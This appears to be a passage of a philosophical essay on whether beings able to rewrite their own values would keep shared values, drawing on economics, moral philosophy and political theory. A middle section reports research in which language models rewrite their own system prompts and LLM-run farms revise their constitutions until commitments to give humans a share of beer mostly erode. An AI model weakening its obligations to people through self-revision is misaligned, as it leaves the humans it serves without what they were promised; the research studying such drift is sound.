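So far the beings have changed by accident or by following their neighbours. They could also drift apart by each choosing what seems best to them. *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) presents an economic model of people who choose their worldviews, which then shape how they judge their experiences. They judge a new worldview partly by their present standards and partly by the standards it would give them. This resembles Pettigrew's proposal that Ada should give her later self some say.

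In the simplest version there are two worldviews and two actions. A person puts a weight α on the first worldview and the rest on the second, and can choose any new weight α′ between 0 and 1. They choose the one that maximises:

(1 − λ)U(α′, z(α′)) + λU(α, z(α′))

Here z(α′) is the action they would take after the change, and U(α, x) is how much they enjoy action x when their weight is α. The number λ is the weight they give to their present outlook. A lower λ means more of what Bernheim and colleagues call mindset flexibility.

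Suppose that one worldview favours looking after the forest and the other favours composing music. Each rates its own activity at 10 and the other at 4, and λ is one half. Ada puts 51% of her weight on the forest, so she has three main options:

- If she stays as she is, she will look after the forest, which is worth 0.51 × 10 + 0.49 × 4 = 7.06.
- If she becomes a pure forest lover, she will do the same work and enjoy it more, which is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7.06 = 8.53.
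- If she becomes a pure musician, that is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6.94 = 8.47.

Ada becomes a pure forest lover. Ben, who puts 49% on the forest, gets the same figures reversed and becomes a pure musician. They started out almost identical and each made a sensible choice by their own standards, but they now want different things.

Bernheim and colleagues proved that, in cases like this, there is a threshold α* such that anyone below it moves to 0 and anyone above it moves to 1, while someone exactly on it may go either way. The proof relies on each worldview's preferred action bringing more happiness under that worldview than under the other. The same result holds for people who look ahead over many periods, and they stay at the extreme once they reach it.

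If all 1,000 settlers put about 80% of their weight on the forest, they would all come to value only the forest and would agree more than before. They split only if some of them are above the threshold and others are below it. This makes random drift more dangerous, because a population that has drifted close to the threshold can split even when its members still differ only slightly.

Flexibility matters less than one might expect. Someone with λ = 1 judges everything by their present outlook, as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agents do, and gains nothing by moving to an extreme. But if Ada had a λ of 0.99, she would still gain 0.03 by becoming a pure forest lover, so she would do it if changing had no downside, though even a small downside would stop her.

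The condition about happiness matters more. Bernheim and colleagues showed that if one worldview makes people happier than the other whichever action they take, everyone ends up with the happier worldview. People who start far from it may get there in stages, keeping their old activity for a while. The settlers would then all agree, but the founders' values would be lost. This seems quite likely when beings can design their own outlooks, since some of them will probably think of one that makes them pleased with everything. People with low flexibility could hold out if no other worldview let them enjoy their favourite activity as much as their own did, but a worldview that made them pleased with everything probably would.

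### Language models that rewrite themselves

Language models follow written instructions that they can easily rewrite, so researchers have run small experiments on this. Most test one model at a time. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models an empty system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation) and let each rewrite it, test the new version and decide when to stop. Each model did this nine times: three with no goal, three with the goal of being happier, and three with the goal of being better.

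The models stopped by choice in 31 of the 54 runs, and whether they stopped depended more on the model than on the goal. Two Claude models stopped in all 18 of their runs, usually within a few versions, while GPT-4o stopped in one of nine. Stroganov extended one of GPT-4o's other runs to 101 versions. Typically, about 30% of the distinct words in each prompt were new, though the prompts didn't get longer. Yet honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing in the prompts of all six models, including throughout the 101-version run.

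This looks more like a pull towards a fixed point than a random walk, possibly because the models could rewrite their instructions but not their training. The same trained model judged every new version, an advantage the settlers don't have. Stroganov also measured the text of the prompts, and a model may describe itself as honest in every version while its behaviour changes.

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) also found that when coding agents could revise the values that guided their work, the best-performing sets of values got worse and the worst-performing ones improved. But agents with different values can perform equally well, so this is only weak evidence that their values converged.

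Groups of agents that don't deliberately rewrite their values still drift a little. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) studied posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Individual agents' posts drifted modestly in different directions, and the agents as a whole did not become more alike. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) simulated conversations between personas with assigned values. Only 1.9% to 6.4% of the personas drifted by the strict measure, depending on the model. But many personas with moderate values ended up with more traditional and survival-minded ones, so the population as a whole had moved. The drift measure used each persona's first two conversations as its baseline, so it would have missed any persona that abandoned its assigned values immediately.

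In the experiment closest to the settlement, the economist Sylvain Chassang simulated 100 farms, each run by a language model with a short written constitution (*Interactive Alignment*, 2026). Half grew barley and half grew hops, and they had to trade to make beer. Each farm decided how much of its beer to give to humans and how much to invest in growing. In each run, all 100 farms started with the same constitution, which told them to give humans at least half. After every round, each farm revised its constitution and had a one in four chance of also rewriting one principle from scratch. Chassang ran the 100-round simulation ten times for each of three starting constitutions.

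With the basic constitution, humans got 13.9% of the beer over the whole run. They got 21.6% when the constitution also had a rule to refuse trade with partners that weren't committed to giving at least 40%, and 26.7% when it had a further rule to refuse partners that weren't selective about their own partners. By the last 20 rounds, the humans' share had fallen to about 6% under all three constitutions. Most farms weakened their promises to humans, added conditions to them, or replaced them with notes about which seeds grew best, rather than suddenly becoming selfish.

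A population that began with identical values mostly lost one of them within 100 rounds of revising itself. But Chassang replaced 40 farms every round, and farms that had invested more in growth were more likely to supply the replacements, so selection must have caused some of the loss. The revision instructions may have contributed too, because farms were asked for useful new observations while each constitution was limited to ten principles of 50 words. Running the same farms without replacing any would show how much of the loss came from revision alone.

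Chassang suspects that revision is biased in any case, because there are many more ways to weaken or forget a principle than to rediscover exactly the same one. The random walk is similar when values have many dimensions, since most directions lead away from the starting point and very few lead back.

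## The view that reflection leads to common principles

If settlers' values change at random, they will keep diverging unless something brings them back together. Some philosophers think reflection would do this. Reflection here means working out what to want with better information, sounder reasoning and fewer contradictions. On this view, a settler might spend 300 years caring only about music, but would reach the same principles as everyone else if it thought long and well enough.

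Those principles might differ from the founders'. If reflection showed that forests don't matter for their own sake, the settlers would share values again, but they would have lost one of the two values they started with.

### Reasons to expect agreement

The philosopher Michael Smith made the boldest claim of this kind in *The Moral Problem* (1994), where he argued that all fully rational beings would want the same things. He was trying to reconcile three ideas, which he restated in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024): morality is objective, moral judgements have some necessary connection with motivation, and, as David Hume thought, people are moved to act by a desire plus a belief about how to satisfy it. These are hard to reconcile because people's desires differ, and a belief about an objective fact doesn't seem able to motivate anyone who lacks the right desire.

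Smith's solution was to call something desirable if everyone would want it once their desires could stand up to criticism. This requires a being to have no false beliefs, have all the relevant true ones, and deliberate correctly, which largely means making its desires more general and getting them to fit together. Hubin (1999), in *Converging on values*, rejects Smith's claim but gives a good example of how people might come to agree. Two people want their friends to flourish and don't care about strangers. When they try to make their desires more systematic, they find no difference between friends and strangers that they are willing to defend, so they both come to want everyone to flourish.

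Smith also thought that history supported his view, because moral argument tends to produce agreement and has helped to end disputes that once seemed as hard to resolve as today's. He expected more agreement as religious thinking declined and people got better at critical thinking.

Moral realists have a further reason for hope, because they think there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone wants. Careful beings might discover the same ethics independently, just as mathematicians who have never met can prove the same theorem. Derek Parfit wrote in 1984 that non-religious ethics was at a very early stage, so nobody could yet predict whether it would reach agreement as mathematics has. Human brains may also be bad at ethics. Bostrom compared even the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. The settlers might do much better.

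In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, proposed a more cautious idea called coherent extrapolated volition. He wanted a superintelligent AI to work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished they were, and had grown up together for longer. The AI would act on those wishes where they agreed. The proposal can therefore succeed even if people would never agree about everything. It also requires agreement only among humans, while Smith's view requires it among all possible rational beings.

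The condition that the beings grow up together could make a large difference. Beings who argue with one another for centuries may come to share principles they wouldn't reach alone. But beings who simply copied one another would also agree, so their agreement wouldn't show that they had reflected well.

### What the beings would have to agree about

Smith included all possible beings because he wanted to rule out agreement by luck. If everyone alive happened to want only pleasure, they would agree, but they would have agreed on something else if they had started with different desires. The founders of the settlement don't need such a strong claim, since they all start with the same desires. But after their desires have drifted for a long time, their descendants may differ from one another as much as humans would from aliens, and they would agree again only if something close to Smith's claim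 were true.

Even that might not give them shared values. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, points out that Smith's kind of agreement allows each desire to be about the person who has it. If all rational beings wanted only their own pleasure, they would count as having converged. Yet Ada would want her own pleasure and Ben his, just as two people might each want to be the rich one. Smith did expect some of the desires to be about everybody, such as a desire that people flourish or receive equal concern and respect. If he was right about those, the settlers would share some values in the full sense.

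Matters of taste raise another difficulty, because no amount of reflection seems likely to make everyone prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Smith answered that rational beings could still agree on what to do if they had a particular taste. He prefers beer to wine, but he can accept that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to visit the good wine bar. Sobel thinks this works for tastes but not for what the philosopher Allan Gibbard called ideals. Gibbard disliked spinach but was willing to eat it if he came to like it. His opposition to cruelty was an ideal, because he wanted not to be cruel even if he came to want to be.

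So rational beings would have to agree on which of their preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and also hold the same ideals. This matters among beings that can rewrite themselves. Suppose Ada treats her love of the forest as an ideal, while Ben treats his as a taste. At present they rank every future of the forest the same way. But if the forest becomes a nuisance, Ben will rewrite himself to stop loving it, and Ada will refuse to.

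Sobel also rejects Smith's claim that nobody has any reasons unless rational beings would converge. He argues that someone who likes chocolate has a reason to choose it whatever other beings would want after reflection, and he can't see what more the reason would need. Smith's claim would make the obvious fact that people have reasons to avoid pain evidence for convergence, so if Sobel is right, the optimist needs other evidence.

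There is little historical evidence for Smith's view. Sobel notes that people have often reached moral agreement through force, bad arguments, religious authority, or persuasive speakers. Much of the remaining agreement arose between people who already shared a moral vocabulary and upbringing. Smith needs cases in which very different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic. Sobel thinks Smith hasn't given any, and the settlement's early centuries wouldn't provide any either, because all its members started out alike.

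### A coherent being with terrible aims

The philosopher Sharon Street argues that some beings would never come to share these principles, however well they reasoned. Her best-known example is an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who wants above all to torture people for fun. He knows all the facts, makes no errors of logic, and has no conflicting desires. Street thinks that what a being has reason to do depends on the values it happens to start with, so this Caligula has reason to torture people, and more reflection would not give him reason to stop.

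Most people find that hard to accept. One of Street's replies is that such a being would have to meet very strict conditions, which no actual human is likely to meet. The real Caligula presumably had other wants and some confused beliefs, so an argument might have persuaded him. This reply is less reassuring in the settlement, where a being that enjoyed cruelty could delete any compassion it had left and quickly make itself perfectly coherent.

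A realist can reply that coherent values can still be mistaken, just as a consistent set of beliefs about physics can be entirely false, and that Caligula might be making this kind of mistake. Street answers by comparing the situation to a lottery. If there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, countless coherent beings each hold a different view of them, and it would be surprising if humans happened to have the winning ticket. But this assumes that each view is about equally likely to be true. A realist who finds it much more plausible that torture is bad than that it is good will reject that assumption, though Caligula could also reject it because he finds his own view more plausible.

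Street has also defended a stranger character invented by Parfit, a man who cares about his pleasure and pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses a version in which his preferences change at midnight, so that when Tuesday comes he bitterly regrets the choice. Street observes that his earlier and later selves are then practically at war, with the earlier ones plotting to make sure that the Tuesday self suffers. A settler that often rewrote its preferences could have the same kind of conflict with itself, and each of its selves could be perfectly rational by its own standards.

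### Too many ways to reflect

Hubin argues that reflection could also separate beings that, unlike Caligula, start close together. For example, two people might disagree slightly about how progressive income tax should be. After both learn all the relevant facts and make their views more systematic, one could become a radical egalitarian while the other comes to favour laissez-faire.

Hubin also thinks that two beings with identical desires could reflect without making any mistakes and still end up with different desires. He imagines wanting to eat strawberries, raspberries and oranges, but not blackberries or tangerines. Someone who wanted to treat all berries alike and all citrus fruits alike could start wanting blackberries and stop wanting oranges, which would leave them wanting only the berries. Or they could start wanting both blackberries and tangerines, which would leave them wanting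 all five fruits. Each method changes two desires, and nothing in the original five favours one over the other, so the settlers could split here just as they could over the circular preferences about cities.

Smith came to accept that his original argument failed. He now illustrates the problem with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, both excellent reasoners. Each considers the other's premises carefully and finds grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, while Shcanlon concludes that morality consists of principles people could agree to live by. To say that one of them started from bad premises, Smith would need to know which conclusions ideal reasoners reach, which was what he was trying to prove. In 1994 he had blamed such failures on groupthink or intellectual arrogance, but he now admits that he couldn't define either without assuming the answer.

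The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has worked through a similar problem for anyone who thinks that a person's true values are the ones an idealised version of them would have. If a machine had "make paperclips" written in a particular slot, its designers could make it cleverer without touching the slot. Humans have no such slot. Their desires, habits and beliefs are tangled together, and the idealisation is supposed to turn this tangle into a consistent set of values. So someone has to choose how to do it, and there seem to be three ways to make that choice:

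- They could use one method for everybody, such as giving each person full information. But facts alone don't say how to settle a conflict between two things a person wants for their own sake. The order in which someone learns the facts might also change where they end up.
- They could use whatever method the person now prefers. But people are often torn about this too, and their preferences about how to reflect could be as mistaken as any others.
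- They could use the method that an idealised version of the person would choose, but they would need a method of idealising the person first. Almost any method can pass a test of self-approval, because someone brainwashed into loving paperclips will probably be grateful for the brainwashing.

Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors. This being can't explain why, except to say that it's a bit like happiness. The present Carlsmith would rather have a world of happy puppies. If he went through the changes that produced this being, he would agree with it about the mirrors. But a persuasive enough novel would also make him agree with an egoist, and that doesn't show he should read it.

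In the settlement, Ada could really make a copy of herself, let it reflect for 1,000 years, and ask it what she should want. If the copy came back talking about mirrors, she would have to decide whether it had discovered something or gone wrong. Becoming like the copy wouldn't help her decide, because she would then be certain to think it had discovered something.

Carlsmith suggests that people who hope for agreement could settle for partial agreement. Hardly any of his possible idealised selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible, so he can conclude that he shouldn't devote his life to it. The settlers' idealised selves might similarly agree that torture is bad while disagreeing about mirrors. Yudkowsky's proposal would still apply where they agree, but the settlers wouldn't rank all futures the same way.

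### If there are moral truths, and if there are none

In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that convergence on common principles faces serious obstacles whether or not moral realism is true.

Suppose first that there are moral truths. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the correct view would probably strike most people as very strange, because it need not be close to what people already want. Whether beings would act on it depends partly on how moral beliefs relate to motivation. Externalists think that someone can sincerely believe an act is wrong and be no less inclined to do it. If so, all 1,000 settlers could learn the truth and carry on as before, much as many people today believe they should give more to charity and don't. Internalists think that a moral belief always brings some motivation with it. If they are right, anyone who learned the truth would be motivated to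 some degree to act on it, but a settler who foresaw this might prefer not to learn it.

Suppose instead that there are no such truths, and that what is good for each being to pursue depends on what it would want after reflection. There is then little gap between knowing what is good and wanting it, since the conclusions come from the being's own attitudes. But nothing outside the beings leads them to the same answer. They have to decide how much different goods matter, whether more of a good thing becomes less valuable as it accumulates, and how much to trust intuition over simplicity. Moorhouse and MacAskill call these free parameters and see no reason to expect beings with different starting points to set them all the same way.

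They conclude that the most popular position, that humans would agree with one another but not with aliens or AIs, is less plausible than it looks. Shared human nature is too weak to settle so many details. Either something about the world leads all sorts of beings to the same view, or even humans won't agree. If so, the settlers' common origin wouldn't do much to keep their values shared in the long run.

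The argument is strongest for beings that want the best possible future and have the technology to build it. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that only a narrow range of futures would be anywhere near the best, so small disagreements about value lead to large losses. The founders' values were less demanding. Many futures contain a standing forest and no suffering, and settlers who disagreed about the details of happiness could still want both. But they would still rank some futures differently, and better technology would give them more such futures to choose from.

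### Two utilitarians

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the problem with two people who both become classical utilitarians, meaning that they want the greatest possible total of happiness minus suffering. Although they share this goal, they still need to decide which experiences are the happiest, and which brains or computers would produce them most efficiently.

Suppose Ada and Ben have 1,000 units of energy for creating happy minds. A simple mind uses one unit and feels a steady, warm bliss. A complex mind uses 100 units and feels something like the joy of understanding a great piece of music. Ada and Ben can make 1,000 simple minds or ten complex ones. Both value a simple mind's experience at 1, but Ada values a complex mind's at 50 and Ben values it at 200.

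| | Total value of 1,000 simple minds | Total value of 10 complex minds |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,000 | 500 |
| Ben | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Ada after trying the complex experience | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Ben after trying the simple experience | 5,000 | 2,000 |

Suppose Ada wants to make only simple minds and Ben wants to make only complex ones. Each thinks the other's plan would waste half the possible value. They agree about what each kind of mind is like and how much energy it needs, and they hold the same moral theory. They could split the energy or make some other trade, but this wouldn't change what either of them wants.

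An obvious way to resolve the disagreement is to try the experiences. Beings that can rewrite their own minds can do this much better than humans can, so the power to change may help them agree. But suppose Ada tries the complex experience and now rates it at 200, as Ben does. Ben tries the simple bliss, is astonished by it, and now rates it at 5. They have swapped sides and still disagree, as the last two rows show. They might come closer to agreeing if each tried both experiences, but only if they reacted in the same way.

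A realist could say that an experience's value is part of its nature, and that anyone who has a good experience will tend to notice how good it is. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this idea has some merit, though they aren't confident in it. If it's true, Ada and Ben should agree after enough trials. But people who spend time in a machine that produces bliss might come to value bliss above everything else only because the machine strongly rewarded their brains. Carlsmith uses this case to ask how anyone could tell insight from addiction. Both would produce the same change in what Ada and Ben say they value, so even if the two agreed, they wouldn't know which was the cause.

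The intensity of an experience may also be a psychological fact, which would settle part of the dispute without any moral truths. Ada and Ben could measure intensity and still disagree about whether an experience twice as intense is twice as good, or whether the complexity of a joy adds to its value.

### When reflection comes with the power to rewrite

People often conclude that they should do something and then fail to do it because they are lazy, scared or tempted. Beings that can rewrite themselves needn't have this problem. If Ada concludes that she should give half her land to newcomers but finds that she doesn't want to, she can make herself want to. This could close much of the gap that externalists see between belief and motivation. She needs some motive to make the change, but a faint one that lasts a few minutes may be enough if the change is quick and permanent.

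A faint reluctance to give away the land could have just as large an effect. If the externalists are right, Ada could delete any desire to give it away and still believe that she should. If the internalists are right, she can't keep the belief without the motive, so she would have to delete the belief too. Either way, she could get rid of an uncomfortable conclusion more thoroughly than any human can. Because she can change so easily, her future may depend on whether she first acts on a generous mood or a selfish one.

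Hubin describes someone who loves dangerous sports and realises that this frightens his family. He cares more about not frightening them, so he has a reason to get rid of his love of danger, even though he values danger for its own sake. Reflection can therefore give a being good reasons to change its final preferences. But a settler in this position could remove the conflict just as well by ceasing to care whether it frightened its family. The choice will depend on which preference is stronger at the time, so two settlers with the same conflict could make opposite changes.

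The settlers may also refuse to reflect. Suppose Ada still rates looking after the forest at 10 and composing music at 4, and thinks serious reflection has a 70% chance of turning her into a composer. By her present preferences, reflecting is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8, while not reflecting is worth 10. She should reflect only if she values finding out what is best and acting on it at more than 4.2.

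If Ada's deepest preference is for whatever is best to happen, reflection doesn't threaten it. She might learn that forests don't matter and stop protecting them, but only her view of the means would have changed. If all the settlers had this preference, and there were truths for them to find, they could converge without giving up their values. But Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that many people are like this. Most people like particular things and want more of them. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that after countless years of reflection they would give the money to strangers, but they would still buy the present.

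Those who do reflect can choose a method that favours what they already value. Today's politicians pick advisers who broadly agree with them. A settler could go further by having copies of itself reflect in many different ways, then adopting the method whose conclusions it already likes. Ada would choose a method that favours forests, and Ben one that favours music. A hundred years later, both could truthfully say that their values had survived long and careful reflection. The settlers could prevent this by agreeing on a method before anyone knew what it would conclude, provided that nobody rewrote themselves to reject the result.

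### A new argument from what agents are

Smith still thinks that all reflective beings are subject to the same moral requirements. His new argument starts from the idea that some kinds of thing come with a standard for judging their members. A good parasite, for example, gets plenty of nourishment from its host. Agents are beings that form beliefs about how to get what they want and act on them, so there are better and worse agents too. The best ones would reliably do what they have reason to do, both in the situations they face and in others they might have faced.

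An agent might be unreliable in this way because its earlier self, which wanted something different, has got in the way of its later self, or because other agents interfere. Smith argues that ideal agents would therefore have two desires. They would want everyone to have the ability to learn how to get what they want and to get it, and they would want not to interfere with anyone using that ability, unless that person's aims involve interfering with others. Both desires extend to an agent's own future selves. On this view, any being that lacks them is open to criticism as an agent, whatever else it wants.

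This argument fits the settlement better than the 1994 argument because it was built for beings whose desires change over time. It counts against both Caligula, who interferes with his victims, and the man whose earlier selves plot against his Tuesday self. A powerful being might object that it can satisfy its own desires by dominating everyone else. Smith replies that such success is fragile, since it would fail in situations where the being was not more powerful than the others.

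Caligula could still admit that he is a poor example of an agent and ask why he should mind. A parasite that spared its host would be a bad parasite, but this gives it no reason to do more harm. Smith's argument works only if the standard for agents has an authority over them that the standard for parasites lacks. He can reply that reflective beings can't help being agents, but this doesn't distinguish them from parasites, which can't help being parasites either.

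The agreement Smith now argues for is also fairly limited. Ada can help others and not interfere with them while loving the forest, and Ben can do the same while loving only music. Of Smith's two desires, only the desire to help would be a shared value, because it is about everyone. The desire not to interfere is about each being's own conduct, much like a desire to obey the law oneself.

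## The view that common rules can replace common values

Some economists and political philosophers think even less agreement is needed than Smith's later argument requires. They think beings with very different values can live well together if they all follow the same rules, so it may not matter much whether the settlers' values diverge.

### Choosing a country

Hanson argued for this view in "Prefer Law To Values", a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias. He asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. Most would want to live near people they already knew and liked. Apart from that, they would want a place where others valued their skills, the things they enjoyed were cheap, and they had little need to fear theft or violence. Hardly anyone would look for a nation of short, stupid or sickly people, or choose by comparing answers to the World Values Survey, which asks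 people around the world about their beliefs.

Hanson thinks people should use similar tests to choose their immigrants and their robots. As long as robots are not vastly more capable than humans, people should want them to be law-abiding and as capable as possible, because capable robots make better trading partners. Once robots are vastly more capable, humans will have few skills to sell, and choosing robots will be more like choosing a country to retire to. Retirees live on savings, so it matters most that their neighbours respect property. Hanson is optimistic that robots will do this if they use the same law among themselves as with humans. They would then presumably find it hard to rob humans without weakening a law that protects their own property.

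He allows that values matter a little, because new neighbours might vote to overturn the law or become unhappy enough to revolt. Some people also have what he calls meddling preferences, which are about how others live. But he thinks peace and productivity usually matter more than these concerns.

But the founders of the settlement have a meddling preference of this kind. They want nobody there to suffer, including people they will never deal with. If Ben rewrites himself to value suffering and then makes himself suffer on his own land, he breaks no law and takes nothing from anyone, but the founders have lost part of what they wanted. Common rules could therefore give the settlers peace and wealth without preserving what the founders cared about.

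### A smaller thing to share

The commenter who treated respect for the law as one more value could add that if the settlers' other values drift, their respect for the law should drift too, and they will lose their rules as well. A defender can reply that respect for the law is much less to share than a complete set of values.

Common rules require less agreement than common values, partly because each person's respect for the law only has to be strong enough to outweigh the gain from breaking it. Suppose Ben would gain 3 by stealing Ada's piano but counts breaking the law as a loss of 5. He leaves the piano alone, and would do the same if he counted the loss as 4 or 400. But for two settlers to rank every possible future alike, they must care about forests and suffering in exactly the same proportions.

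This protects the settlers only for a time. Suppose each settler's respect for the law changes by random steps with a typical size of s, and everyone starts 20s above the level that keeps them honest. After 100 steps, about 2% of the settlers would have too little respect for the law. After 400 steps, about 16% would.

Many settlers may also obey the law without valuing it. Ben needs instruments, quiet evenings and somebody to trade with, and he will get these more reliably if he and his neighbours respect one another's property. If he rewrites himself to love chess, he will still need a board and opponents. A rule that helps with almost any aim can keep its support through most changes of aim, whereas a settler who stops loving the forest usually has no reason to protect it. This may be the best argument for relying on rules among beings that can rewrite themselves. But Ben has this practical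 reason to obey only as long as he would lose more than he gained by breaking the law.

### When one side grows stronger

The political philosopher John Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, thought agreements of this sort were fragile. He called them a modus vivendi, roughly a truce. His example is a treaty between two states with conflicting aims. They write the terms so that neither would gain by breaking them, and both know this. But each is ready to pursue its own goals at the other's expense, and may do so if circumstances change.

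In the sixteenth century, both Catholics and Protestants thought a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Rawls argues that if they agreed to tolerate each other, the agreement would end as soon as either side became dominant.

Suppose the settlement has split into a forest party and a music party, which each hold half of its land. The land is worth 100 in total. A war would destroy 30, and the winner would take the remaining 70. If each side has an even chance of winning, war is worth 35 to each and the truce is worth 50, so both keep the peace. If the music party grows until it has an 80% chance of winning, war is worth 56 to it, which is more than the 50 it gets from the truce.

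The two sides could avoid war by changing the terms. If the music party took 60 and left 40, both would do better than by fighting, since war is worth only 14 to the forest party. But the music party could demand more whenever it grew. If it became certain to win, the forest party's only protection would be the 30 that a war would destroy. Rawls objected to leaving basic rights open to such bargaining because it raises the stakes of politics and makes everyone more insecure and hostile.

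Some political scientists are less worried. Adam Przeworski, James Fearon and Barry Weingast have modelled democracies in which people act from self-interest. A party that loses an election may accept the result because it expects to win a later one. A party in power may respect the constitution because citizens would resist together if it didn't. Under the right conditions, self-interested citizens have good reason to compromise, and such an arrangement can survive changes in who is strongest.

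Rawls's solution was an overlapping consensus, in which people with opposing views of life accept the same principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. One person might support religious freedom because her faith teaches that belief must be free. Another might follow Kant or Mill, and a third might think that fair cooperation matters more than whatever conflicts with it. Rawls tests whether a group belongs to the consensus by asking whether it would keep to the principles if it became dominant.

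Rawls makes common rules more stable by bringing back one shared value. He says that citizens would share the aim of giving everyone justice, which is a shared value in the full sense because the aim is about everyone. It still covers much less than a whole view of what makes life good.

Rawls also thought that a truce could grow into a consensus. Most people have never worked out exactly how their religion or philosophy relates to their politics. They may first put up with fair institutions because the alternative is endless conflict, then come to appreciate them. Trust grows as each side sees the other keeping to the rules. If people later notice a conflict between the rules and their wider beliefs, they may well change the beliefs. He suggests that it is hard to believe in the damnation of people one has long cooperated with on fair terms.

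The settlers might find both steps harder. Rawls expects the change to take generations, and he assumes a human psychology in which fair treatment produces trust, but a settler could remove that response in an afternoon. Rawls also claims only that the consensus survives shifts in power as long as the views behind it are "affirmed and not revised". Someone who tolerates her neighbours because of her faith might delete the faith, and her new outlook might give her no reason to tolerate anyone.

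The rules would therefore need support under most of the views that settlers might come to hold, as well as under those they hold now. Rawls's approach in *Justice as Fairness* (2001) helps a little. He started from the idea of fair cooperation among free and equal citizens, rather than looking for a compromise among the doctrines that people happened to hold, and hoped that people with many different doctrines could accept the resulting principles. Principles that assumed less about the settlers' present values could last longer than a compromise fitted to those values, which would go out of date quickly.

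### Agreeing on the ruling

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, doubted that people need to agree even on principles of justice. He pointed out that judges disagree about fundamental questions but still have to decide many cases quickly. They often do so through what he called incompletely theorised agreements, in which they settle who should win and a fairly narrow reason for it without addressing the deeper reasons. People can agree that a 60-mile-an-hour speed limit makes sense, and that it applies to a particular driver, without a theory of criminal punishment.

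In one of his examples, which suits the settlement well, people can support the same law protecting endangered species for different reasons. Some think humans have duties to nature, others care about ecological stability, and others hope that an obscure plant will provide a new medicine.

Suppose all 1,000 settlers vote for a law to protect the forest. Of these, 400 love the forest for its own sake, 300 want it to prevent floods, and 300 hope to find medicines in it. If chemists then learn to make every medicine in a laboratory, the law loses 300 supporters but still has 700. If everyone had supported it for the medicines, it would have lost them all at once. So a law can be safer from changes in values and circumstances when people support it for different reasons.

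But technology may remove several reasons, one after another. If a good flood wall were built, only the 400 who love the forest would still have a reason to keep it, and they would be in the minority. Any agreement about means could break down in the same way, including the one between the hedonist and the preference-satisfaction theorist who vote for the same hospitals.

Sunstein's approach also needs people to accept rulings they dislike. The judges agree on particular cases, but they work within a court system whose authority almost everyone already recognises. The settlers would need to agree on a similar authority before they could leave the rest unexplained.

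### Communities that people can leave

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed in 1974 that people who can't agree on how to live together could live in separate communities, within what he called a "framework for utopia". He thought people differ too much for any one community to be best for all of them. Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) describes his alternative as a community of communities, in which everyone has the same basic rights and can join any voluntary association that will accept them. An association may have very strict rules but can't force anyone to join.

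Nozick reached this view through a thought experiment. You can imagine a world with any people and arrangements you like, but everyone in it can also imagine worlds and move to them. If you design a world in which the others exist to serve you, they will leave for one they prefer. A world is stable if nobody in it can imagine another stable world where they would rather live. People want different things, so there will be many stable worlds. The framework is meant to be the nearest real equivalent of this imagined system.

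Beings that can change their own preferences would often move between communities under this framework, but its rules wouldn't have to change. If Ben stops loving music, he can leave the musicians and join the chess players.

The philosopher Chandran Kukathas would let communities do more than Nozick would. He describes a good society as an archipelago of many associations that live under their own authorities and tolerate one another. They needn't share a conception of justice or treat their own members in a liberal way. He argues that people have a deep interest in living by their conscience, so they must be free to associate with those who agree with them. Members are protected mainly by their freedom to leave.

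Critics such as Susan Moller Okin have replied that leaving can be close to impossible for someone whose community gave her little education and taught her from childhood that outsiders are wicked. The power to rewrite preferences makes this problem worse. A community could require newcomers to rewrite themselves before joining so that they would never want to leave. Everyone in it would have agreed to join and would be free to leave, but nobody ever would, so it would pass Nozick's test of stability. Nozick thought that a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery, so he might have accepted such a community too.

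A right to leave also does little for people who want something that can't be moved. Rawls denies that a right to emigrate makes political authority voluntary, since people normally enter their society at birth and leave it at death. The settlement has only one old forest, and Ada would have to leave it behind if she moved. She and the people who want to clear the forest need a way to decide what happens to it.

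### Promises that others can check

Computer scientists faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when they wanted programs from different makers to deal with one another. The languages they had designed for these programs, called agents, defined messages by what the sender privately believed and intended. In Arcol, a language from France Télécom, an agent could tell another agent something only if it believed the statement and thought the other agent didn't. A seller therefore couldn't close a negotiation by saying "Okay, so the price is $5", because the buyer already knew the price.

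The computer scientist Munindar Singh argued in 1998 that such definitions couldn't work among independently built agents. If an agent announces that it is raining, nobody can check whether it followed the standard, because nobody can establish what it believes. Two agents may store the same sentence in a part of memory called "beliefs" and behave differently, and many agents have no such part. In practice, an agent would count as following the standard if its designer said in writing that it did.

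Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. People already treat some messages this way. Someone who bids for an expensive item at Sotheby's owes the money, whether or not they meant to pay. In Singh's example, a seller called Avi must answer requests for prices, quote the same price to everyone within a set period, and honour a quote if the buyer replies in time. The buyer, Bob, must make sure his cheque doesn't bounce. Anyone who sees the messages and payments can tell whether Avi and Bob have done these things, so the makers of Avi and Bob can keep their designs secret.

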